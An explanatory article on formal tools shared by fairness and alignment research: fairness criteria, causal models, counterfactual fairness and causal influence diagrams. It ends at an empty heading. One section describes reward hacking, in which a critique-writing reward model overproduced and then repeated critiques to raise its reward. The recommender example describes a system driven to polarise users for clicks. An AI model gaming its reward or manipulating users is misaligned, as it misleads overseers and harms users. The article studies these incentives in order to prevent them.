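# Formal Tools Shared by Algorithmic Fairness Research and AI Alignment Research

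## What do fairness and alignment research study, and what would it mean for them to share a tool?

Algorithmic fairness research is the technical study of unjust differences in how automated systems treat people or groups. It typically examines programs that score loan applicants, rank job candidates or estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. AI alignment research studies technical ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend, and much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The two fields share much of their mathematics. Researchers in both draw causal graphs, ask what a system would have done if one fact had been different, work out which behaviour a training target rewards, and maximize one quantity while keeping another within a limit.

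*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from each field. In the fairness example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades, and wants accurate predictions that do not treat students differently because of gender or race. In this hypothetical cohort, race influences which high school a student attended, and the school influences later grades. The model's inputs include the high school but not race. An accurate model will use the school, so its predictions will still vary with race.

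The other example is a recommender, an algorithm that picks posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks during training. Its designers hope it will pick posts that match the user's interests. But posts can also change the user's opinions, and a user in a heightened emotional state may click more predictably, so showing polarising content can raise the click rate.

In both cases the designers specified a target, and training pushed the system towards the best way of hitting it, which included something nobody had asked for. The grade predictor is harmful because of which facts about a person influence its output, and the recommender because of how its output affects the person.

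### Measuring fairness between groups

Fairness researchers have proposed dozens of numerical criteria, most of them variants of three. In the notation used here, A is the sensitive attribute, a trait such as race or gender that should not affect a decision, or should not affect it in certain ways. Y = 1 means that an applicant would pass the first year, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts a pass, so the university admits the applicant.

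Demographic parity requires the same admission rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most selected group. Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity if pass rates really differ between groups. A university can also satisfy it by choosing thoughtfully within one group and at random within the other.

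Equalized odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, compares only people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

Each group must have the same chance of admission among applicants who would pass, and also among those who would fail. The prediction may depend on group membership, A, but only through the outcome, Y. A perfect predictor always meets this requirement. However, the criterion relies on Y as recorded, so it gives no protection if that outcome is a biased stand-in for merit.

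Calibration by group applies to a score R between 0 and 1, such as a predicted probability of passing. It requires the score to mean the same thing for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and group a.

Calibration requires, for example, that 70 percent of the applicants who score 0.7 pass in every group. Ordinary training often achieves this approximately, because the most accurate possible score is calibrated for every group that can be identified from the inputs. For a yes-or-no prediction, the nearest equivalent is that the same share of admitted applicants should pass in each group.

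A hypothetical cohort shows how these demands conflict. Suppose that in each group the model admits 80 percent of the applicants who would pass and 10 percent of those who would fail.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would pass | 30 | 60 |
| Admitted, would pass | 24 | 48 |
| Admitted, would fail | 7 | 4 |
| Admission rate | 31% | 52% |
| Share of admitted who pass | 77% | 92% |

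Equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails, and so does the four-fifths rule, since 31 is only about 60 percent of 52. The shares in the last row differ too. No cleverer choice of numbers would have avoided that. If t is the admission rate among those who would pass, f the rate among those who would fail, and p the fraction of the group who would pass, then the share of admitted applicants who pass is

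tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, this share must also differ, unless t or f is zero. A university must therefore decide which kind of equality it wants, and the formulas don't determine which it should choose.

### Reward models and reward hacking

In alignment research, the target is often a trained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure, known as RLHF. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Researchers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). People are therefore expected to split evenly between answers with equal scores, and to pick an answer that scores one point higher about 73 percent of the time. Finally, researchers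 train the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The reward model's score only estimates what people value. Reward hacking occurs when training optimizes this estimate too well, so that the model scores highly without doing what the score was meant to measure. A reward model that is accurate on average over the human comparisons can still fail badly, because training favours the answers it overrates, which may have been rare or absent in the comparison data. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical symptoms.

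*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives two examples from training a reward model that writes critiques of answers. The researchers first rewarded the model for recall, the share of the points in a human critique that its own critiques also covered. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The researchers then tried a similarity measure that also penalizes extra points. After long training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, which again raised the reward for the critiques while the reward for the final judgement fell. To remedy this, they added an instruction to check for repetition first to the prompt that computes the similarity.

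### A causal language

Rates and correlations don't show why a pattern exists. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women who applied to its graduate programmes, but in four of the six largest departments women had the higher admission rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Whether that amounts to discrimination depends on what led them to those departments, which the admission figures don't show. Similarly, if a reward model gives long answers high scores, length itself may be raising the scores, or good answers may tend to be longer.

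Both fields approach such questions with structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a random background factor. The background factors are independent of one another and represent everything the model leaves out. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, and the arrows cannot form a cycle.

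Here is a small model of the university's applicants, with invented numbers:

- A, the group, is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- S, the school, is 1 (well funded) if U ≤ 0.4 + 0.4A, and otherwise 0, where U is a random number between 0 and 1.
- G, the grade, is 60 + 10S + E, where E is −5, 0 or +5 with equal probability and stands for effort.

In the graph A → S → G, a student's group (A) affects their grades (G) only through whether they attend a well-funded school (S). In group 0, 40 percent of students attend a well-funded school, and the average grade is 64. In group 1, 80 percent do, and the average is 68.

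An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others alone. Setting S = 1 for everybody, written do(S = 1), raises the average grade to 70 in both groups, which closes the gap. Intervening differs from observing. Learning that a student attended a well-funded school raises the probability that the student belongs to group 1 from one half to two thirds. Under do(S = 1) that probability stays at one half, because moving students into well-funded schools does not change which group they belong to.

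A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. Take a student in group 0 who went to a poorly funded school and earned a grade of 65. What would the grade have been had the student belonged to group 1? *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the answer by a procedure with three steps:

1. Abduction: adjust the background factors to fit what happened. A grade of 65 from a poorly funded school means E = +5, and attending that school means that U was above 0.4.
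2. Action: set A = 1. The threshold for a well-funded school rises to 0.8.
3. Prediction: recompute the rest. Two thirds of the values of U between 0.4 and 1 lie below 0.8, so the grade would have been 75 with probability 2/3 and 65 with probability 1/3, about 71.7 on average.

That is well above 68, the average under do(A = 1), because the calculation uses what we can infer from the record about this student's effort and luck.

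The answer also depends on an easily missed assumption about how chance assigns students to schools. Suppose instead that each student has two independent random numbers, one that decides the school if the student is in group 0 and another if the student is in group 1. This model produces the same data as the original and the same result under every intervention. But a student's bad draw in group 0 now gives no information about the draw in group 1, so the chance of a well-funded school becomes 4/5 and the average counterfactual grade becomes 73. No survey or experiment on these variables could distinguish the two models, which is a persistent problem for any test of fairness or robustness that relies on counterfactuals.

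Counterfactuals can also be nested. In the recommender example, one can ask how often a user would click on the usual post if they held the opinions that a different post would have produced. Everitt and colleagues use this construction to isolate the effect a post has on clicks through the user's opinions, excluding its direct appeal.

The last term is d-separation, a way to read off the graph which variables carry information about each other once certain facts are known. In a chain such as A → S → G, group membership helps predict the grade only when the school is unknown. Among students from well-funded schools, the average is 70 in both groups, so knowing S blocks the path. A fork works the same way. If the school also affected an entrance test T, giving G ← S → T, grades and test scores would be correlated, and comparing only students from the same kind of school would remove the correlation.

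A collider, where two arrows meet, does the reverse. It blocks a path unless we know its value or the value of something it causes. School and effort both affect the grade, S → G ← E, and are unrelated in the whole population. But among students with a grade of 65, everyone from a well-funded school has E = −5 and everyone from a poorly funded one has E = +5. Knowing an effect of the grade, such as an admission decision, also opens the path between school and effort. A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. Those two are then statistically independent given the set, whatever numbers the equations contain, so the graph alone can be enough to establish which inputs are useless to a predictor.

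### How two fields come to share a tool

Scientific fields often share mathematics, and this need not mean much. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2016), in *Model templates within and between disciplines*, observe that the same forms of equation and computational methods recur across very different disciplines. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, argues that researchers can sometimes spell out how a formal model moves to a new field, without relying on a vague sense that the two subjects are alike. It is worth establishing how a tool came to be used in both fairness and alignment research, because that history affects what we can infer from the overlap.

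One way the two fields can come to share a tool is transfer, in which researchers in one field adopt a method from the other. The evidence for transfer is a citation at the point where a paper introduces the tool, preferably along with a recognizable feature of the original, such as its exact definition. A mention in a list of related work is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that the researchers knew of the earlier paper.

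Alternatively, both fields may have drawn on a common source. The most likely ones are Pearl's theory of causality and operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating under constraints. Papers in both fields would then cite the older work for the tool and have no need to cite each other. Anthropologists face the same difficulty, known as Galton's problem, when they compare customs. Two societies with the same custom are not two independent pieces of evidence if both inherited it from a third. Similarly, the use of Pearl's graphs in both fairness and alignment research is poor evidence that the two fields' problems are alike, since epidemiologists use the graphs too.

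Independent invention would be better evidence that the two fields' problems are really alike, because researchers in each field would have reached the tool without help from the other. It is also the hardest to prove. A missing citation doesn't establish it, because ideas also spread through talks, reviewers and shared co-authors. Close dates, different notation, different proofs and the researchers' own accounts are stronger evidence together than alone.

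*Agent Incentives* contains traces of all three routes. Its diagrams combine Pearl's causal models with the influence diagrams of decision analysis, which researchers built to help people make decisions long before anyone applied them to trained AI systems. Its analysis of the grade predictor uses the definition of counterfactual fairness from Matt Kusner and colleagues and cites them for it, which is a clear transfer from fairness research. *Agent Incentives* also reports, in a footnote, that two other teams, both including the causal inference researcher Elias Bareinboim, independently proved one of its results, on when a graph allows a piece of information to be useful to a decision-maker. Those proofs appeared in 2020, after Everitt and colleagues had posted a 2019 preprint of their work, so the dates alone don't rule out borrowing. The evidence for independence is the footnote itself,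 written by the researchers who had published first and had the least to gain from conceding it. This independent invention took place within causal inference and neighbouring fields, so it does not show that fairness and alignment researchers reached the same tool separately.

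## What does counterfactual fairness require, and does the idea hold up?

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all compare one group with another. Counterfactual fairness compares each person with themselves: a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined this using a structural causal model. For a person whose sensitive attribute is A = a and whose other recorded features are X = x, a predictor Ŷ must satisfy

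P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. U stands for the person's background factors. Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the prediction that results when we set the attribute to a′, keep the background factors, and recompute everything the attribute influences. Both sides condition on the same recorded facts, so they concern the same person.

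The definition does not require accuracy, so a coin flip satisfies it, and it does not specify which attributes are sensitive. It is stricter than requiring equal average predictions under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). Kusner and colleagues point out that a predictor could pass that weaker test even if race strongly harmed half the population and strongly helped the other half.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

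Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, but race has no effect on accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

- A, the group, is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- U, the driver's aggressiveness, has mean 0 and variance 1. The insurer cannot observe it.
- X, a score for how red the car is, equals 2A + U.
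- Y, the driver's expected yearly claims in dollars, equals 500 + 100U.

The insurer deletes race from its data and fits the best straight line from car colour to claims, which is 450 + 50X. It quotes $550 to a driver in group 1 whose car scores 2. To test that quote:

1. Abduction: 2 = 2 × 1 + U, so U = 0. The driver is of average aggressiveness.
2. Action: set A = 0.
3. Prediction: the car's score falls to 0, so the quote falls to $450.

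The driver pays $100 more because of race, although their expected claims are $500 in both worlds. Half of the variation in the colour score comes from race, and the insurer's formula treats a red car the same whether it reflects a group's taste or aggression.

If the insurer fits a formula to both colour and race, it gets 500 + 100X − 200A. The quote is then $500 in both the actual and counterfactual worlds, because the last term subtracts the part of the colour score that race produced. A predictor that uses race can therefore pass the test when one that omits race fails it.

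But adding race to the inputs does not always make a formula counterfactually fair. If garages overcharged members of group 1, adding $40 to their claims, the most accurate formula would be 500 + 100U + 40A, and its quotes would change with race. Kusner and colleagues recommend predicting only from variables that the protected attribute does not affect, which always satisfies the definition. Few recorded features are unaffected by race or sex, so in practice this usually means estimating background factors.

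They tested this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from undergraduate grades and entrance test scores. One of their fair models estimated the part of each score explained by race and sex, and used only the remainder. Another inferred a hidden variable called "knowledge". The typical prediction error was 0.873 for a conventional model with all features, 0.894 for a conventional model without race and sex, 0.918 for the model using remainders and 0.929 for the one using inferred knowledge. Switching race changed the predictions of both conventional models, including the one that never received race as an input.

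Kusner and colleagues ran that last test on data simulated from their own causal model, so it shows how the predictors behave if the model is right. They also believe that race and sex bias the first-year grades themselves. If so, some of the lost accuracy had come from reproducing that bias.

### Allowing some routes and not others

The basic definition forbids every effect of the protected attribute on the decision, which is sometimes stricter than people want. In the Berkeley admissions case, someone who considers the choice of department the applicant's own might accept the part of the admissions gap explained by that choice, and object only if departments treated equally qualified men and women differently.

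Path-specific effects separate the two. To measure the direct effect of gender on admission, we set gender to "male" on the arrow that leads straight to the decision, but let department choice take the value it would have had for a woman. In any graph, we switch the attribute along the chosen routes and leave it at its baseline value along the others. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect along routes that people judge unacceptable. They cite a 1996 US court opinion in which the question is whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

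The acceptable routes vary from case to case. In Nabi and Shpitser's example of a construction firm, gender should not influence hiring directly or through the number of children an applicant has, but it may through a test of physical strength. For an accounting job, influence through the strength test would be unacceptable too. Once someone has decided which routes are acceptable, they fit the model that best explains the data while keeping the effect through the unacceptable routes within a stated range.

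They applied the method to records from Broward County, Florida, of defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. For illustration, they treated prior convictions as an acceptable route for race to influence the prediction. In an ordinary model, switching race from white to Black along the direct route multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. Restricting that figure to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. Deleting race instead lowered it to 64.0 percent. These results depend on which routes are considered acceptable, and anyone who thinks that biased policing produced some of the convictions would have to constrain that route as well.

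In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) object that this approach discards too much information about individuals, because it removes an unfair influence on a feature by averaging over the values the feature might take. Suppose a firm relies on supervisors' ratings, and supervisors rate women two points lower than equally good men. Averaging erases the difference between a woman rated 4 and a woman rated 6. Chiappa and Gillam would instead add the two points back, giving corrected ratings of 6 and 8. They would leave a strength score unchanged if the firm judged the influence of sex on strength acceptable.

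The correction requires a stronger assumption than Nabi and Shpitser's constraint does. It assumes that the model's equations are correct for each individual, while their constraint limits an average effect, which can sometimes be determined from data without those equations. Even the average effect may be impossible to determine from the data if an unrecorded factor influences both a feature and the decision. In that case, Nabi and Shpitser advise measuring the factor, constraining a larger set of routes whose effect can be estimated, or calculating bounds. They reject deleting inconvenient arrows from the graph, because a prediction that is fair in the altered model may not be fair in the world.

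### Can race or gender be switched?

All these calculations set A to a different value and leave the rest of the model as it was. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what sex and race are. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow is a separate mechanism that one could alter without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with Catholicism. Attending Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. Yet a modular graph implies that if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would remain the same cause with the same other effects.

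They make the same argument about Berkeley. The expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means socially, so sex would mean something else in a world where women applied to mathematics as often as men. We therefore cannot judge whether admissions in this world were discriminatory by how that world would treat women. They add that an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes is being irrational but is not discriminating in the same sense, because society has no pattern of expectations about earlobes. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the patterns that a causal graph labels as effects of sex.

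Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would make sense of switching a person's race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to switch. If race is a position in a social hierarchy, it is doubtful that one can change it for a single person without changing the hierarchy. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may require race to be a biological trait, a view they regard as scientifically outdated. They also ask what should stay the same about a person whose race changes, and argue that no causal model provides a neutral answer.

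Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Experimenters already change the race an employer perceives by sending identical applications under different names, and researchers test language models with similar swaps. Kasirzadeh and Smart respond that "perceived race" still presupposes an account of race. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, rejects the broader argument in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), denying that the complexity of race prevents any meaningful aspect of it from being a cause.

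The name experiments support this defence only for the last step, where a decision-maker reacts to an applicant. Changing the name on a form does not change the school the applicant attended or the test score they earned there, and counterfactual fairness is supposed to cover those influences too. A modeller who wants to include them could specify a mechanism, such as segregated housing, and ask what changing it would do. That question is clearer, but it is no longer about giving one person a different race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose a different kind of diagram, which would show the practices that make up a social category, but they do not give a procedure for using it to choose a predictor.

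### Do causally fair policies make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, mostly set aside the question of what race is and examine what happens to an institution that adopts these definitions. They consider a college with limited places, whose stakeholders want more graduates and a more diverse student body. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could afford another policy that every stakeholder prefers. They prove that policies satisfying several causal definitions, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness, are almost always dominated in this way, under these conditions:

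- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how much diversity matters.
- The value that stakeholders place on applicants varies smoothly, without large clumps of applicants who have exactly the same value.
- "Almost always" has a mathematical sense. Exceptional populations exist, but they are as rare as a randomly drawn number that happens to be exactly one half.
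- For path-specific fairness, the theorem covers definitions that compare applicants within a finite number of categories, with at least two categories represented in every group.

This is because every efficient policy uses a single cut-off for each group. The number of places and one of the fairness equations determine those cut-offs, so the remaining equations hold only by coincidence. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, every causal definition tested led to a policy that produced fewer graduates and less diversity than an alternative.

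Under counterfactual fairness, the best permitted policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. Suppose the highest chance of admission for any applicant is 90 percent. The counterfactual selves of applicants with that chance, who belong to the other group, must also have a 90 percent chance on average. None can have a higher chance, so each must have exactly 90 percent. If a change of race could have led to any test score, then everyone in the other group must have a 90 percent chance, and by the same argument in reverse, so must everyone in the first group. Adding the applicants' ages, which race does not affect, allowed the college to select by age but still not by test score.

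The argument fails if switching race changes everyone's score by the same amount. A college can then satisfy the definition by using cut-offs that differ between groups by that amount. The insurance example avoided a lottery because race added exactly 2 to every driver's colour score, and the law school model that used remainders relied on a similar assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. The definition also permits a predictor that uses the background factors directly, but a college can only estimate those factors from recorded facts.

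Silva argues that counterfactual fairness is a requirement on predictions about individuals. He treats allocating scarce places as a separate decision, in which a college can take account of diversity and other aims. He does not present this distinction as a reply to the theorem, and he concedes that the original paper blurred prediction and decision. Nilforoshan and colleagues explicitly study decisions, so their result does not apply if a college requires counterfactual fairness only of its predictions. The college then has no guarantee, however, that its admissions decisions are counterfactually fair.

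Another doubt is that the stakeholders all care about graduation and diversity, but none gives independent weight to treating an individual the same way across counterfactual worlds. Someone who does value this could reject the supposedly better policy. Graduation rates may also reflect unfairness that continues after admission. Silva suggests that institutions could share the burden of failure, for example by helping struggling students transfer to another programme, instead of rejecting applicants because they are likely to be treated badly.

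### Is it only demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue with two theorems that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. If that is right, the causal model is unnecessary. The first theorem takes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and defines the hidden background variable as the prediction itself. This variable is independent of the group, so a predictor that reports it does not change when the group does. The second theorem shows that if background factors are independent of the sensitive attribute, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity.

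Silva rejects the first theorem because a background factor in a causal model is a claim about how the world produced the data, and calling a prediction a background factor does not make it one. His counterexample is a predictor that outputs how many standard deviations each person's score is above or below their group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

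For someone one standard deviation above average, the prediction they would have received in the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's scores in the two worlds. If ρ = 1, the prediction stays at 1 and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, the counterfactual prediction averages 0.5 and varies around that, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. No data can determine ρ, because nobody observes the same person in both worlds.

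Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity is not sufficient once someone has fixed the causal model, and say their theorem covers cases where the analyst may choose the model. They thereby give up the equivalence, because a model chosen to make a predictor pass is no evidence that the predictor is fair. They also report that two simple methods for equalizing groups outperformed three counterfactual fairness algorithms. Silva objects that one of the three only deleted the sensitive attribute, the practice counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

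Silva does accept the other theorem, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, in the simplest setting, where nothing confounds the attribute and the definition forbids its whole effect. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of Berkeley admissions without confounding, so a statistical test that rejects demographic parity also rejects counterfactual fairness. Such a test does reject demographic parity for Berkeley's overall admission rates, though applicants' choice of department may account for the whole gap between men and women.

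### What real data can establish

An auditor can detect unfairness without knowing the full model, as the earlier example of the student from a poorly funded school shows. That student's average counterfactual grade depended on an untestable assumption about how the student's luck in one group relates to their luck in the other. If we keep the equation for grades and allow every such relationship that the data permit, the average must lie between 71.7 and 75. The student's actual grade was 65, so a predictor that simply reports the grade is unfair under all of these models.

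*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) extends this idea to cases where the causal graph is also unknown. The procedure searches for all the graphs that could have produced the data and discards those that contradict expert knowledge. It then samples counterfactual probabilities that fit the data under each remaining graph and reports a range for the chosen fairness measure. Valério et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, focus on the graph. They repeatedly resample the data, infer the possible graphs each time, and calculate how much the fairness results vary across the graphs. They demonstrate the method on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, and assume there are no hidden variables.

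That assumption is hard to defend for income, where family wealth and many other unrecorded factors matter. Allowing for hidden factors usually widens the range. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, an auditor can report a counterfactual disparity without choosing among the models. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with both fairness and unfairness, and the auditor can narrow it only by measuring more factors or making stronger assumptions.

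## How does a causal influence diagram reveal what a system is trained to respond to or control?

Counterfactual fairness is a test of a finished predictor. A causal influence diagram (CID) can help a designer work out, before training, whether the training target will favour an unfair predictor. A CID is a causal graph that also marks an agent's decisions and what training maximizes. An "agent" here is any system that chooses an output, including a program that only predicts grades. An "incentive" is a property of the agent's training target and surroundings, and the term does not imply that the program wants anything.

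### Building the diagram

The diagram for the university's grade predictor has three kinds of node:

- Chance nodes are facts that the predictor does not choose: race, gender, high school, education and the student's eventual grade.
- The decision node is the predicted grade.
- The utility node is accuracy, the quantity that training maximizes.

The diagram has a path race → high school → education → grade → accuracy, and another arrow runs from the predicted grade to accuracy. An arrow into a decision, called an information link, marks something the agent observes before it chooses. The predictor has information links from high school and gender, but not from race. In this hypothetical cohort, gender affects neither schooling nor grades.

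The diagram summarizes a structural causal influence model, which has an equation for every variable except the decision. The missing equation is the policy, a rule that turns the agent's observations into a decision. Once we supply a policy, we have an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

The earlier model of applicants provides a numerical version if we treat its two groups as races and let the school stand for the education it provides. Students from well-funded schools average 70 and others average 60. If utility is minus the squared error, the optimal policy predicts 70 for students from well-funded schools and 60 for everyone else. Its average squared error is 16.7, all of it due to effort.

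*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) traces the history of these diagrams. Ronald Howard and other decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s. Only the arrows downstream of a decision had to be causal, and the others could represent correlation. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined influence diagrams with Pearl's structural equations, which makes every arrow causal.

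### Four incentives and how to test for them

Two of the four concepts come from decision analysis. One is the value of information of a variable, which is how much the best achievable utility rises if the agent observes that variable before deciding. If the agent can't observe the high school, its best policy is to predict 66 for everybody, and the average squared error is 40.7. Observing the school therefore has a value of 24, and observing gender has a value of 0.

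The value of control over a variable is how much the best achievable utility would rise if the agent could also set that variable. A predictor that could set every student's grade to 65 would never be wrong, so the value of control over the grade is 16.7.

These quantities describe what would help an agent, even though the agent may have no way to get it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would gain if its opponent resigned at once but usually has no move that would bring this about. Everitt and colleagues therefore use two further concepts that take account of what the agent can observe and influence.

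A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision, in at least some circumstances, when that variable changes. A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if influencing it is a means by which the agent can change its own utility. Formally, for every optimal policy π*, there must be some possible set of observations o and some alternative decision d such that

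E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o], with both averages taken under π*.

U(X_d) is a nested counterfactual, the utility that results when the agent makes its usual decision but X takes the value that decision d would have given it. The student's grade has no instrumental control incentive, because no prediction in this diagram can change the grade.

Each concept has a test that uses only the graph:

| Incentive on X | Possible only if |
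|---|---|
| Value of information | X is not downstream of the decision, and is d-connected to a utility the decision affects, given the decision and its other inputs |
| Response incentive | A directed path runs from X to the decision, after removal of unneeded information links |
| Value of control | A directed path runs from X to a utility, after removal of unneeded information links |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path runs from the decision to a utility through X |

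An information link from an input to a decision is unnecessary if the decision and its other inputs d-separate that input from utility. In the grade diagram, two paths connect gender to accuracy. The first goes through the predicted grade, and knowing the prediction blocks it. The second goes from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, then through education and the real grade to accuracy. Knowing the prediction unblocks this path, because the prediction is a collider, but knowing the high school blocks it. We can therefore delete the link from gender. The link from high school must stay, because the school affects the real grade through education, which the predictor does not observe.

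Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that when a test rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has it, whatever its equations. Completeness means that when a test does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it.

The response incentive criterion is sound because some optimal policy ignores every unneeded input. If no path from X reaches the decision through the remaining links, changing X cannot change what this policy does. Completeness is harder to prove because d-connection shows only that an input and the utility can be correlated, and a correlation need not affect which decision is best. The proof therefore constructs a model in which the path from X gives the agent information about the utility that every optimal policy must use.

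X can have an instrumental control incentive only if a path runs from the decision through X to utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change utility, so U(X_d) always equals U. If there is such a path, suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The best choice is 1, which earns a utility of 1. Replacing X with the value it would have had under a choice of 0 reduces the utility to 0, so X has the incentive.

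### The grade predictor

After we delete the link from gender, the path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the graph allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

The numerical model contains an incentive to respond to race. Its optimal policy predicts 60 for a student in group 0 from a poorly funded school. Had that student belonged to group 1, they would have attended a well-funded school with probability 2/3, in which case the policy would have predicted 70. No other policy is as accurate, so a policy must respond to race to be optimal.

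*Agent Incentives* proves (Theorem 14) that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. Without a response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and that policy is counterfactually fair. Conversely, if an optimal policy does not randomize, the recorded facts fix its actual decision, so the two sides of the fairness definition differ whenever switching the attribute could change that decision.

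Kusner and colleagues' advice to avoid inputs that depend on a sensitive attribute would exclude both high school and gender. A predictor that receives gender could, for instance, add two points to every man's predicted grade, but this would make it less accurate, so training does not favour it. Theorem 14 distinguishes this avoidable unfairness from unfairness that a more accurate predictor must have.

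The grade predictor has a response incentive on race, even though learning a student's race would not improve its predictions once it knows the school. Carey and colleagues discuss a stricter rule that finds an incentive for unfairness only if the sensitive attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. Their example is a predictor of car accidents that uses home addresses. Race influences where people live, but once the address is known, race adds no information about recorded accidents. Under the stricter rule, neither the accident predictor nor the grade predictor has an incentive for unfairness. That may satisfy someone who objects only to systems inferring race, but both predictors remain counterfactually unfair.

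The university could instead withhold the high school, as Carey suggests. This removes both the path from race to the prediction and the response incentive. In the numerical model, it also raises the average squared error from 16.7 to 40.7. Learning a student's race would now reduce the error by 4, whereas before it was useless. Any remaining input correlated with race or school, such as a postcode, would become more useful for the same reason. The redesign therefore works only if the diagram includes all such inputs.

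### The recommender

In the recommender's diagram, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The user's original opinions affect both the choice of posts and the user's later opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and through those later opinions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm user clicks on 30 percent of balanced posts and 25 percent of polarising ones. Polarising posts agitate the user, and agitation raises the click rate for either kind by 20 percentage points. Showing balanced posts therefore gives a click rate of 30 percent and showing polarising posts gives 45 percent, so the optimal policy shows polarising posts.

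The test for an instrumental control incentive on the later opinions is to keep the polarising posts but give the user the opinions that balanced posts would have produced. The click rate falls by 20 points to 25 percent. Those 20 points depend on agitating the user, so the incentive is present. The recommender cannot have this incentive on the original opinions, because nothing it shows can change them.

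Carey and colleagues propose training the system to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. In the example, balanced posts would score 30 and polarizing posts 25. Changing the user's opinions would no longer affect the score, so the system would have no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions. However, the click model must not include the effects of changed opinions. Designers might ensure this by fitting it to data from an experiment that shows each user only one post.

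Carey's later version rewards the clicks a user would give after seeing posts that leave their opinions unchanged. Designers would have to infer these counterfactual clicks, and Carey cites work that does so from gradual shifts in users' behaviour, though this requires added assumptions. Both the earlier and later versions are path-specific objectives, which ignore a decision's effects along chosen causal paths.

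### When a response is the goal

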